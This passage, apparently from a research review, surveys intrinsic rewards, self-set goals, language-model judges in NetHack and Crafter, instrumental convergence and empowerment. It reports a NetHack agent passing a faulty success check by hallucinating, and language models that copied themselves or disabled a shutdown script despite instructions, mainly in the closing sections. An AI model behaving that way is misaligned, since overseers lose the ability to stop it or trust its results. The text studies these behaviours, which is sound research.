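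### Choosing goals for coverage or progress

*Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) chooses goals for variety and ignores difficulty. It maximises the mutual information between the goal and the state the agent reaches, which favours varied goals and reaching them accurately. To make the goals more varied, it picks states from past experience and gives each a weight of q(s)^α, where q(s) is the state's estimated probability and α is between −1 and 0. If a door was open in 10 per cent of a robot's stored images and the probability estimates are correct, images with the door open make up 10 per cent of the goals with α = 0, 25 per cent with α = −0.5 and 50 per cent with α = −1.

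Pong and colleagues tested Skew-Fit on a real robot arm that saw a door through a camera and had no task reward. The robot began to open the door occasionally after three hours and almost every time after five and a half, with a final success rate of 95 per cent. Without Skew-Fit, the same learning method began to open the door only after five hours. In simulation, Skew-Fit was the only method tested that made much progress in moving the ant through a labyrinth. Unlike the entropy methods that train a single exploring policy, it produces a policy that a user can direct to a chosen state. But an agent can't always reach a rare state on demand. If the camera could see a television showing static, Skew-Fit would presumably keep setting random pictures as goals.

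Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, choose goals by learning progress. A simulated arm can practise several kinds of goal, such as reaching a point, pushing a cube, lifting it or stacking it on another. The agent regularly tests itself and compares its recent success rate on each kind with its earlier one. With N kinds of goal, it chooses kind i with probability

p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) × |LPᵢ| / Σ|LPⱼ|

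where LP is the change in success rate and ε sets how often it picks at random. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the agent's success rate has risen by 0.3 on pushing and 0.1 on lifting, but hasn't changed on reaching or stacking. It then practises pushing 65 per cent of the time, lifting 25 per cent, and each of the others 5 per cent. The formula uses the absolute size of the change, so the agent also returns to goals at which it is getting worse.

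The arm learned to reach first, then to push, lift and stack. Another experiment added up to seven impossible goals, which involved cubes that moved at random out of reach. The agent's advantage over one that chose goals at random grew with the number of impossible goals. A further test shifted the agent's perception of one cube's position. The agent recovered 95 per cent of its earlier performance after 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 when goals were chosen at random.

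An agent using this rule would mostly ignore coin flips, although a lucky streak in a few self-tests could look like progress. Choosing goals by progress rather than by intermediate difficulty may make little difference when practice eventually improves the agent's performance on every reachable goal. Florensa and colleagues tried both rules on the ant and found that it learned very similarly under each.

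Researchers call agents that set their own goals autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines them as agents that generate their own goals and learning signals. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) describes them as goal-conditioned agents that choose what to pursue in an environment without rewards. How much these agents choose varies. CURIOUS, for example, came with every kind of goal and measure of success already specified, so the agent decided only what to practise and when.

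### Language models that set their own problems

*Absolute Zero* (2025) applies the same idea to a language model, which both writes problems and solves them. The model writes short programs and inputs, then trains on three kinds of puzzle: predicting a program's output, finding an input that gives a certain output, and working out a program from examples. It earns reward for proposing problems that are neither trivial nor impossible for it to solve, and for answering correctly.

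The system checks answers by running the code. It also rejects programs whose output varies between runs, such as simulated coin flips. R-Zero, another system from 2025, trains separate proposer and solver models that start from the same base model. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) explains that R-Zero has no outside check and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. If the solver usually makes the same mistake, R-Zero rewards that mistake.

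Several systems extended the design in 2026. *Dr. Zero* trains agents to answer questions by searching for information, and reports that they match or exceed strong agents trained on human-written data. *MM-Zero* adds a model that writes code to draw images, so the solver can practise on visual problems. *LongZero* applies training without human data to reasoning over long texts. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* keeps only problems the solver gets right in some attempts but not all, much as Goal GAN does in practice. It also mixes 80 per cent new problems with 20 per cent old ones.

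Most of the evidence suggests that the gains soon level off. *Self-Play Only Evolves* describes how such systems improve quickly at first, then become unstable and collapse after a few rounds as the proposer increasingly produces trivial or unsolvable problems. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) traces the plateau to rewards based only on how often the solver succeeds. The proposer learns to write artificially complicated problems that earn this reward but teach the solver little. A problem of medium difficulty is therefore not necessarily useful, which is one reason to have a language model judge whether a goal is worth pursuing.

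*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which the system normally collapsed when it did not filter its training problems or did not tie its rewards to something real. Rising scores can also hide a loss of variety. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which self-trained models became more accurate on their first attempt but gave less diverse answers and did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

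*J-Zero* (2026) reports the clearest exception. It adds a third model that judges answers and trains alongside the other two. In its tests, R-Zero and the related system G-Zero peaked in the second round and then declined, while J-Zero kept improving through the tenth. By then it had gained 9.47 points over the original model on benchmarks with checkable answers and 11.23 points on benchmarks without them.

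The judge learns partly from pairs of answers in which one is better than the solver could produce in a single attempt. Removing these pairs lowered the score by 1.64 points, so a judge that stays ahead of the solver may help delay the plateau. Ten rounds are too few to show that the gains would continue indefinitely, and J-Zero's developers ran the comparison themselves.

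## Language models as judges of what is interesting: Motif and OMNI

An agent that picks goals by learning progress will mostly ignore coin flips, but it can still spend its time on uninteresting tasks. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware. Each arrangement is a new task it can learn, so it never runs out of them. Rewards for novelty or coverage have the same weakness, because each arrangement is also a new state.

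Researchers have tried many formulas for measuring how worthwhile an activity is, and Zhang and colleagues argue that all of them go wrong once an agent optimises them. They propose having a language model judge instead. People often write about what they find useful, surprising or dull, so a model trained on their writing may have absorbed some of their sense of what matters.

### From comparisons to a reward

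*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to reward an agent playing NetHack, a 1987 game in which the player explores a dungeon, fights monsters and collects items. The layout changes with every game. On 10 to 20 per cent of screens, the game prints a short message, such as "The door opens." The language model judges only these messages, so it doesn't have to understand the screen or the controls.

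The method, Motif, has four steps:

1. Collect messages from games played by agents at different stages of training.
2. Show a language model, Llama 2, 500,000 pairs of messages and ask which one in each pair is the better sign of progress. It may also answer "none".
3. Train a small network to give each message a number r that fits these choices.
4. Train a new agent by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on r.

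In the third step, the network assumes that the language model picks message 1 over message 2 with probability

P = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

If "The door opens." has a value of 2 and "It's solid stone." has a value of 0, P is 0.88. Training adjusts the values until these probabilities match the language model's answers as closely as possible.

The agent gets no reward for messages in the lower half of the range. For the rest, the intrinsic reward is r/N³, where r is the message's value and N is the number of times it has appeared in the current game. A message with a value of 2 gives a reward of 2 the first time, 0.25 the second and 0.07 the third. Without this division, the agent got stuck in loops, seeking out armour and weapons that it had no action to use. Motif therefore needs a kind of novelty bonus, but novelty alone doesn't explain its results, because a version that valued every message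 equally was not competitive.

### Playing with and without the score

An agent trained only on Motif's reward scored higher in the game than one trained on the game score itself. Training on both Motif's reward and the game score raised the score further, sometimes to double that of the agents that had supplied the messages.

The agent trained only on the score hurried down the stairs, because new levels and their gold earn points, and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The agent trained only on Motif's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. The agent trained on both rewards used these combat skills to go deeper, although it died sooner.

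Motif also helped when rewards were sparse. In two tasks, the agent earned a reward only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on that reward alone never succeeded, and neither did agents with an added RND bonus. Agents trained only on Motif's reward made significant progress, and those trained on both rewards did even better. On an easier version that required reaching only the second level, RND had the best final result.

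Many of the highest-valued messages were about opening doors or finding hidden passages. Opening a door is an instrumental subgoal. A novelty bonus rewards the agent only when it finds something new behind the door, whereas Motif rewards it as soon as the door opens. The evolved thirst penalty helped in the same way, but finding it took a search over many lifetimes, while the language model had already learned about doors from human writing.

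The language model's judgements also reflected some human preferences. Players start with a pet, and killing it earns points. The score-trained agent killed its pet 99.4 per cent of the time, compared with 33.4 per cent for the agent with Motif's reward, though the second figure varied widely between runs. Designers can change the agent's behaviour by rewording the prompt. Prompting the language model to favour gold made the agent collect more than twice as much of it, and prompting it to favour combat raised the number of kills by 150 per cent.

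### Misalignment by composition

In the hardest task, the agent earned a reward only for reaching the Oracle, a character more than five levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. With both rewards, Motif's agent succeeded in about 30 per cent of games.

However, the agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of steps until it met a yellow mould, then killed the mould and ate the corpse, which made the agent hallucinate. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters. The agent then stayed close to a monster without attacking until the monster happened to look like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted the task as complete.

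Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, meaning that two rewards that can each lead to acceptable behaviour separately can lead to unwanted behaviour when combined. Agents trained on the task reward alone didn't find the trick. With Motif's reward, the agent learned to survive and fight, and the task reward then rewarded it for using those abilities to exploit the faulty check. The language model's judgements were not at fault. A designer who tested each reward separately would have missed the problem.

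The researchers then changed the check so that a hallucinating agent couldn't pass. The agent still found the real Oracle in some games, but less often than it had passed the original check. In another experiment, they kept the faulty check and reworded the language model's prompt without substantially changing its meaning. The agent then learned to go down and look for the Oracle. This improvement is not reassuring, because it isn't obvious from the two prompts which would lead to cheating.

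### Judging during play

Even the agent trained only on Motif's reward depended indirectly on the game score. The messages used in the first stage came from agents that had trained on the score for a billion steps, and agents without that training might have produced far fewer messages showing progress.

Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, removed this dependence. In their system, ONI, a language model labels messages from the agent's games while the agent trains. They compared three ways of using the labels: storing them in a lookup table, training a classifier to predict "helpful" or "unhelpful", and ranking pairs as Motif does. The classifier matched Motif on every task except finding the Oracle. Without any game reward, it beat Motif on three of four measures of progress.

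ONI also limits how often the language model is queried. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced ELLM, in which a language model suggests goals based on a description of the agent's situation, and the agent earns reward for achieving them. Zheng and colleagues point out that this requires a query for every observation, which is impractical over billions of steps. ONI labelled about 810,000 messages in two billion steps, or one for every 2,500 steps. The classifier performed about as well with only 1 per cent of those labels, while the lookup table did much worse.

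They also built a variant of ELLM that needs little compute. It compares the words in a goal with the words in a message, ignoring their order. This variant performed almost as well as Motif on the same tasks, so the early part of NetHack may not require much judgement. But it trained almost identical agents for two opposite goals, collecting gold without killing monsters and killing monsters without collecting gold, whereas ONI trained agents that clearly differed.

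### Skills described in words

A language model can also provide a separate reward for each of several skills. In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) wrote short descriptions of five NetHack skills: exploring a level, going down, going up, trading with shopkeepers and using altars. For each skill, a language model compared pairs of game situations, and the researchers fitted a reward to its choices. A second language model wrote code for when each skill could start and stop, so the skills are options in the sense used earlier.

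When a user describes a new task, the second model writes a program that decides which skill to run next. The skills need no further training. On tasks that involved reaching places, dealing with characters or doing several things in order, this approach beat earlier methods, including agents trained specifically for each task.

This is good evidence that the skills can be reused within one game, and on longer sequences than most skills learned from mutual information have handled. But the same team chose both the skills and the test tasks, and a trading skill is an obvious advantage when a task involves a shopkeeper. As with h-DQN's list of objects, people had already largely decided which subgoals would be useful.

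### Learnable and worth learning

OMNI uses a language model to choose tasks rather than to compute a reward. The agent earns an ordinary reward for completing the task it is practising. Like CURIOUS, OMNI first uses learning progress to set each task's probability of being chosen. It then gives the language model the tasks the agent already does well, and the model predicts which others people would find interesting to learn next. OMNI multiplies the probability of every task the model predicts to be boring by 0.001, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

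Suppose learning progress gives ten tasks a probability of 10 per cent each, and nine of them are "collect 2 wood", "collect 3 wood" and so on. If the tenth is "make a stone pickaxe" and the judge labels only that one interesting, its probability rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 9 × 0.0001), or about 99 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in three environments. For Crafter, they mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring variations and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. BabyAI is a gridworld with 1,364 tasks, such as going to one object and then opening a door. AI2-THOR is a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, so GPT-4 proposed new ones and wrote the code that checked for success. The median numbers of tasks learned were:

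| Tasks counted | Random choice | Learning progress alone | Learning progress and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, the 15 interesting ones | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

A task counted as learned once its success rate reached 20 per cent in the first two environments and 60 per cent in the kitchen. In Crafter, the agent with the judge learned more tasks even when the total included the boring ones, presumably because making better tools also taught it to gather more materials.

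The language model did almost as well as an ideal judge built for comparison. However, most of the boring tasks in Crafter were just an interesting task with a number added. The judge still helped in further tests that joined two interesting tasks or gave the same task another name. This shows that a language model can recognise repetition, which is easier than predicting which of two quite different skills will be useful later. The kitchen result is also hard to interpret, because the agent without the judge practised randomly generated tasks that were usually too difficult. GPT-4's advantage may have come as much from proposing feasible tasks as from proposing interesting ones.

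### Writing new worlds in code

In OMNI, the designers still supply the world. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models write new environments as well, using an existing physics simulator. The system repeats these steps:

1. Pick a task from an archive, find similar ones that agents have learned or failed, and ask a language model for a new task that is interesting and learnable.
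2. Have a language model write code for the environment, the reward and a separate check for success.
3. Compare the new task with the most similar ones in the archive, and discard it if the judge finds it uninteresting.
4. Train an agent on it, starting from the policy for the most similar task that an agent has completed.
5. Add the task to the archive if the agent succeeds. Otherwise revise the environment and try again, and after several failures store the task as failed.

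In one run, simulated robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected one more. After one robot learned to cross a bridge with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both moving segments and gaps, and a robot learned to cross it by training further from the earlier policy. The run shows that old skills helped with new tasks, but not that any single agent became more general, because each robot specialized in one task.

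Removing the requests for interesting tasks and the later check made the tasks less varied and reduced the number that were new, solved and interesting. The second result is partly circular, because a language model again judged which tasks were interesting. The measure of variety is more independent, but it came from runs that skipped training and assumed agents could solve every task.

The check for success was also unreliable. In a study, 50 participants agreed with its results only 72.7 per cent of the time, so the archive probably contained some skills that the robots hadn't learned. Vision-language models might judge success better because they can interpret images of the robot, but Faldor and colleagues tried them and found them not yet accurate enough. Zhang and colleagues had suggested using such a model to judge interestingness too, because it could detect that an agent was close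 to peeling an egg before the agent had earned any reward.

Two other systems give language models more direct control. In *Voyager* (2023), GPT-4 explores Minecraft, builds a library of skills and applies them to unfamiliar tasks in a new world, without changes to its weights. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) keeps Go-Explore's archive but uses a language model to choose which saved state to return to, what to do there and whether a new state is interesting enough to keep.

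### What the judge already knows

These methods are intrinsic only in a loose sense. By Belikov's definition, Motif's reward isn't fully intrinsic, because it depends partly on text that people wrote before the agent existed. Motif's usual prompt also included an instruction to prefer agents that maximise the score, for example by killing monsters or collecting gold. When Klissarov and colleagues removed this hint, the agent performed noticeably worse but still well, so the language model could identify much of what matters in NetHack without it.

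Animals don't start from nothing either, because evolution has already made some useful things rewarding to them. That is a good reason to use a language model as a judge when the aim is a capable agent, but it isn't evidence that an agent can discover useful subgoals from its own experience.

Agents may also learn to exploit the judge. Motif's reward had a slight bias towards longer messages. Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to develop faults once another system optimises against it, and suggest updating it regularly with human ratings. Their experiments hardly tested this, because they never trained the task generator to satisfy the judge. J-Zero's results offer some evidence that updating a judge helps.

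It is also unclear how well these judges would work in an unfamiliar world. Llama 2 could describe NetHack's rules and goal in detail, but an older model, FLAN-T5 XXL, described it as a first-person shooter and would presumably have been a poor judge. Crafter is also familiar, as a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and so are kitchens, which people have written a great deal about. Faldor and colleagues reply that they couldn't find their generated environments online, and that even copies of existing ones would be useful for training. But a new environment can still have parts that behave as a reader would expect. In a world without familiar meanings, a language model might lose its advantage, as people did in Little Alchemy 2.

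## Survival and other instrumental subgoals in agents trained without task reward

Motif's agent learned to open doors because people had written about why doors are worth opening. Staying alive is useful for even more tasks, since an agent that dies can't complete any of them. Some agents learn to survive without being given human writing, a score or even a signal that the game is over.

### Playing games on curiosity alone

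In the study that included the television maze, Burda and colleagues also trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents' only reward was the error of their forward models. The researchers used the game score only to measure how well the agents played.

They also removed the signal that marks the end of a game, because it can reveal what the task rewards. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an agent that earns 1 for every step alive will score highly because long games produce high scores. Without the signal, the agent's estimate of future reward continues into the next game, and death only returns the agent to the opening scene.

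Curious agents with ICM's features outscored random play on three quarters of the Atari games. In Breakout, each missing brick makes the pattern more complicated and harder to predict, so the agent collected points as a by-product of its curiosity. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game in parallel discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

Curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles in two-player Pong, so the score was meaningless. Their rallies still grew longer, until they exceeded a limit of the game software and the background began to change colour at random.

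Burda and colleagues explain that the agents avoided dying because death returned them to scenes they could already predict. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step in new areas and 0.1 in familiar ones, and needs 50 steps to get back to where it died. With γ = 0.99, dying lowers its expected return from 100 by 0.9 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰)/(1 − 0.99), or about 36. The reward has no term for death, so survival is an instrumental subgoal here.

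When an agent is rewarded for novelty, its incentive to survive depends on what happens after it dies. If each new game started in an unfamiliar place, the same reward could favour dying. An agent that has run out of new things to see also loses nothing by starting again.

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity worked so well because game designers guide players through a series of new experiences, so making progress usually means seeing something new. A curious agent's incentive to survive also depends on game design, because the games send dead players back to a familiar start. On some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than random play. The study is good evidence that curiosity can teach survival in games, but weak evidence that it would do so elsewhere.

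### Surviving by avoiding surprise

In some environments, dying is more novel than staying alive. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) placed a simulated humanoid near a cliff edge in one task and on a pedestal where objects hit it in another. Agents trained with ICM or RND learned to jump off, which produced a greater variety of falls. In Tetris, agents trained the same way built increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their scores fell as training continued.

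SMiRL uses nearly the opposite reward:

r = log p(s)

Here p is a model of the states that the agent has visited so far in the current episode. A state with a probability of 0.8 under the model gives a reward of −0.22, and one with a probability of 0.1 gives −2.30. The policy also receives a summary of the model, so it can learn to make a situation familiar and then stay in it.

With this reward, the humanoid learned to brace itself at the cliff edge and to stay on the pedestal. An agent in the shooting game Doom learned to dodge fireballs. In Tetris, the agent learned to play almost perfectly, matching an agent trained on a penalty for dying. New blocks keep falling whatever the player does, so only a skilled player can keep the board predictable.

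Berseth and colleagues call such environments unstable. They measured instability by comparing how much SMiRL and RND each change state entropy relative to random play. In Tetris, SMiRL lowered entropy by 11.9 and RND raised it by only 1.5, so random play already produces almost as much variety as RND, while keeping order takes skill. In the Atari game Gravitar, RND raised entropy by 30.8 and SMiRL lowered it by 26.5. The researchers expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games, because an agent can often keep them predictable without doing anything useful.

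SMiRL can produce subgoals other than survival. In a maze called HauntedHouse, enemies chase the agent, and doors lead to a room the enemies can't enter. The doors move between episodes, so searching for them increases surprise at first. The best agents searched anyway and experienced much less surprise later. Finding a door was an instrumental subgoal because it was useful only as a way to reach a predictable place.

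SMiRL alone didn't explore well enough to discover this strategy, so it needed a novelty bonus based on visit counts. The two rewards are compatible because the bonus compares a state with states from all earlier training, whereas SMiRL compares it with states from the current episode. An agent can therefore try new ways of making each episode predictable.

Curiosity and surprise avoidance can both lead an agent to survive, although neither rewards survival directly. A curious agent avoids death when dying returns it to a familiar starting state, while a SMiRL agent, which is trained to minimize surprise, avoids death when dying produces unusual observations.

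### Survival and the sign of the reward

An agent may also stay alive because each step earns a positive reward. In an appendix, Eysenbach and colleagues discuss this effect in DIAYN, whose reward is log q(z|s) − log p(z). With equally likely skills, log p(z) is a constant, so removing it would not change which policy is best if every episode had the same length.

It matters when the agent can end an episode early. Suppose there are 50 skills and the discriminator gives the correct one a probability of 0.5. The rewards are then:

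| Reward formula | Reward per step | Total over 1,000 steps | Total after dying at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| log q(z given s) | −0.69 | −693 | about 0 |
| log q(z given s) − log p(z) | 3.22 | 3,219 | about 0 |

The agent does best by dying as soon as possible under the first formula and by staying alive under the second, although both formulas rank the skills the same way at every step. Survival therefore depends partly on the reward's sign. Eysenbach and colleagues note that the constant can be left out in tasks where ending quickly is desirable, such as mountain car, where a car has to get out of a valley.

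They also give a more principled reason for the constant. If all of a robot's sensors broke, every skill would look the same, so the discriminator could do no better than chance and the reward with the constant would be exactly 0. Ending the episode also gives 0 from then on, so death earns the same reward as staying forever in a state where the agent's choice of skill makes no visible difference.

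SMiRL has the opposite sign problem because its reward is the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive. If death ended the episode with no further reward, the agent would have an incentive to die. Testing whether an intrinsic reward produces survival therefore requires varying how episodes end, as Laskin and colleagues did for DIAYN on the hopper.

### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently capable AI systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and preserve their goals, whatever those goals were. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument into the instrumental convergence thesis, the thesis that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain subgoals because they help with a wide range of final goals. A machine built to prove theorems and one built to make paperclips could both use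 more computers, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose an agent has two choices. One leads to a single final outcome, A, and the other lets it choose among B, C and D. If the rewards for the four outcomes are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the second choice gives access to the best one with probability 3/4.

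The result doesn't require goals to be drawn at random. If a reward function gives the four outcomes different values, such as 5, 2, 1 and 0, there are 24 ways to assign those values to A, B, C and D. The highest value goes to A in six of them and to B, C or D in the other 18, so most rearrangements favour the second choice, whatever the four values are.

The general theorem compares sets of outcomes in which an agent can remain forever. If one set contains a copy of another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Under a further condition, a strict majority of rearrangements favours the larger set for some reward functions. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so the reward it receives before reaching a lasting outcome doesn't matter.

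In Pac-Man, moving into a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive gives access to thousands of long-run outcomes. Turner and colleagues conclude that the best policy avoids immediate death under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score. Shutdown is often a single inescapable state too, so the same reasoning applies to avoiding it.

They define power as the average value of a state over many possible goals:

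POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the best return the agent can get from s for one reward function, R(s) is the reward for already being in s, and E averages over reward functions. The first factor stops the value from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a state with one permanent outcome has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and a state that offers a choice of three has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

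A choice that gives an agent more power can still be worse for most goals. Suppose there are three equally likely goals. One choice is worth 9 for the first goal and 1 for each of the others, while another is worth 2 for all three. The first choice has the higher average, but the second is better for two of the three goals. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a formal example in which one move leads to more power than another (3/4 versus 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

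### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, and trained agents are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues also point out that designers try to specify good reward functions rather than choosing them at random, though it may be hard to specify one that doesn't reward harmful kinds of power-seeking. The paper doesn't establish when a power-seeking agent would take power from others.

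In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks how much follows from instrumental reasoning alone for agents whose desires are selected at random. He finds that they tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and offer more choices later. He finds no tendency towards the other subgoals on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the tendencies he did find give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

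The choice most likely to be best can still be unlikely to be best. If a thousand choices each lead to one outcome and one more choice leads to three, that last choice is three times as likely as any other to be best, but its chance is only 3 in 1,003, or about 0.3 per cent.

David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading theorems don't show that artificial agents are likely to disempower humanity. In the Pac-Man result, for example, avoiding a ghost keeps the agent's options open but takes nothing from anyone else. A theorem about keeping options open doesn't show that agents tend to seek power at others' expense.

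*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends the argument from optimal agents to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing a parameter can redirect the agent towards different outcomes. This weakens the objection that real agents aren't optimal. It leaves open the harder problem of which goals real training produces.

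The theorem is also only a loose guide to agents with intrinsic rewards. Turner and colleagues cite the curiosity experiments as a case where survival helps with both game-playing and curiosity. However, their theorem assumes that each state has a fixed reward, while a novelty bonus shrinks as the agent gains experience. The theorem also describes only most rewards, so curiosity can be an exception, as it clearly was for the agents that jumped off the cliff.

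### Rewarding options directly

Instead of waiting for an agent to discover that options are useful, designers can reward it for having them. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure of this in 2005, called empowerment. In the notation that Belikov uses, the empowerment of a state s is

ℰ(s) = max over p(a|s) of I(A;S′|s)

A is the agent's action, or a sequence of actions, and S′ is the state that follows. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions, so empowerment measures how much the agent could influence its future, regardless of what it actually does.

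If actions have predictable results, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. In an open cell of a grid, four moves lead to four cells, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. At the dead end of a narrow corridor, three of the moves run into walls and leave the agent where it is. It can reach only two states, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

| Situation | States after one move | Empowerment | States after two moves | Empowerment |
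|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open cell | 4 | 2 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Dead end | 2 | 1 bit | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Permanent "game over" | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

An agent that seeks high empowerment will usually avoid dead ends and death. Unlike state entropy, empowerment would be 0 if every move took the agent to a random neighbouring cell.

Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as an attempt to unify drives as different as saving money, leading a gang and staying healthy, all of which give a person more control. These drives resemble Bostrom's list of instrumental goals, but an empowerment-driven agent is rewarded for control itself. In their simulated block world, such an agent dealt with hazards in ways that kept it alive and let it reach more of the world.

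Empowerment counts the outcomes an agent can bring about, whether or not they would help with any goal. An agent that can set a dial to any of 1,024 positions in one action has an empowerment of 10 bits, compared with 2 bits in the open cell. Belikov warns that such an agent could get stuck playing with a controllable object that has many states. He expects his proposed energy limits to make recharging an instrumental subgoal, because low energy would make the agent's movements unreliable and so lower its empowerment.

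Empowerment is also hard to use in complex environments, because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length. *Mega-Reward* (2019) compares several intrinsic rewards on 18 Atari games and reports that the empowerment-based method failed. It describes applying such information-based rewards to complex games as an open problem. The method that failed uses one approximation of empowerment, so its failure is weak evidence about what an agent with exact empowerment values would do.

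### Three reasons to reach the same state

An agent may seek a state because it helps with a known task, because it helps with most tasks, or because the designers reward the state itself. Several of the earlier systems combine these reasons:

| Example | What makes the agent seek it | How widely it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| The key in h-DQN | The designers reward reaching it, and it earns points | It opens doors in one game |
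| Drinking in the evolved agents | A built-in penalty for thirst | It makes eating possible in every environment used in the search |
| DIAYN's skills | Each skill earns reward for being recognisable | Unknown until someone gives the agent tasks |
| Survival in Breakout | Death would lead to predictable scenes | It helps with nearly any goal in the game |
| Open cells under empowerment | The reward measures available options | They often help, but the measure ignores what the options are worth |

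The search that evolved the agents made a useful subgoal rewarding in itself. Designers who use empowerment try to do the same by hand, with a general formula instead of many simulated lifetimes.

Good scores on later tasks don't show which subgoals an agent has discovered. DIAYN could produce a skill for running forward because running is easy to distinguish from other skills, and that skill would be useful if the next task happened to reward running. To call running an instrumental subgoal, we would need evidence that it helps with many tasks, or that the agent runs in order to get something else.

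No one appears to have directly measured whether discovered skills lead to instrumentally useful states more often than chance. The closest result is theoretical and shows that DIAYN's objective favours borders between skills at narrow passages such as doorways. Turner and colleagues describe such bottlenecks as convergently instrumental and cite a 2002 method by Ishai Menache and others that looks for them directly. But a border at a doorway only separates two skills, and neither skill has to learn to go through the door.

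A small gridworld would be enough for a first test. Researchers could calculate the POWER of every cell exactly, train skills without a task, and check whether the skills spend more time in high-POWER cells than random policies do. They would need to repeat the test with fixed-length episodes, so that a positive reward for staying alive couldn't account for the result.

### Agents that empower people

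An assistant can also try to increase a person's empowerment instead of its own. It can do this without knowing what the person wants, because keeping options open helps with many goals. Turner and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents that maximised a human player's empowerment were helpful, while agents that minimised it behaved like opponents.

Vivek Myers and colleagues made the idea more practical in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). Their method estimates a person's influence on the future with learned representations related to successor features, so it doesn't have to list every possible sequence of actions. They tested it with simulated people in gridworlds and in the cooking game Overcooked.

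*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), by Evan Ellis and colleagues, applies the approach to language models that help programmers. The assistant learns to write the predictable parts of a program and to stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. In a small user study, participants generally preferred this assistant to the alternative. However, predictability is only a proxy for empowerment, since a predictable line can still contain a decision the programmer would want to make.

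An assistant can also empower one person at someone else's expense. In *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak and Max Kleiman-Weiner placed two simulated people in gridworlds with an assistant that maximised the empowerment of only one of them. In some layouts, this significantly decreased the other person's influence and reward. Maximising their joint empowerment reduced the harm, but the person the assistant was meant to help then earned less reward.

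This failure occurs because the reward measures a person's empowerment, which can rise when a bystander loses the ability to interfere, just as an agent's own empowerment can. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the reward helps only if the designers know whom to include and how to weigh one person's options against another's.

### Do language models pursue instrumental goals?

Language models trained by reinforcement learning differ from agents trained without task reward, because they first learn from human text and then usually from task rewards. They can still be used to test whether instrumental goals appear in capable systems. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of such tests and compares models trained directly on task success with models trained mainly on human feedback. It reports cases in which a model asked to make money tried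 to copy itself. The models differ in much more than their training rewards, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish tested survival more directly in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Each model worked through a series of simple tasks and learned partway through that a script would shut down its computer before it could finish. Several models sometimes disabled the script, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Instrumental convergence predicts this behavior, because a model that is switched off can't complete the remaining tasks.

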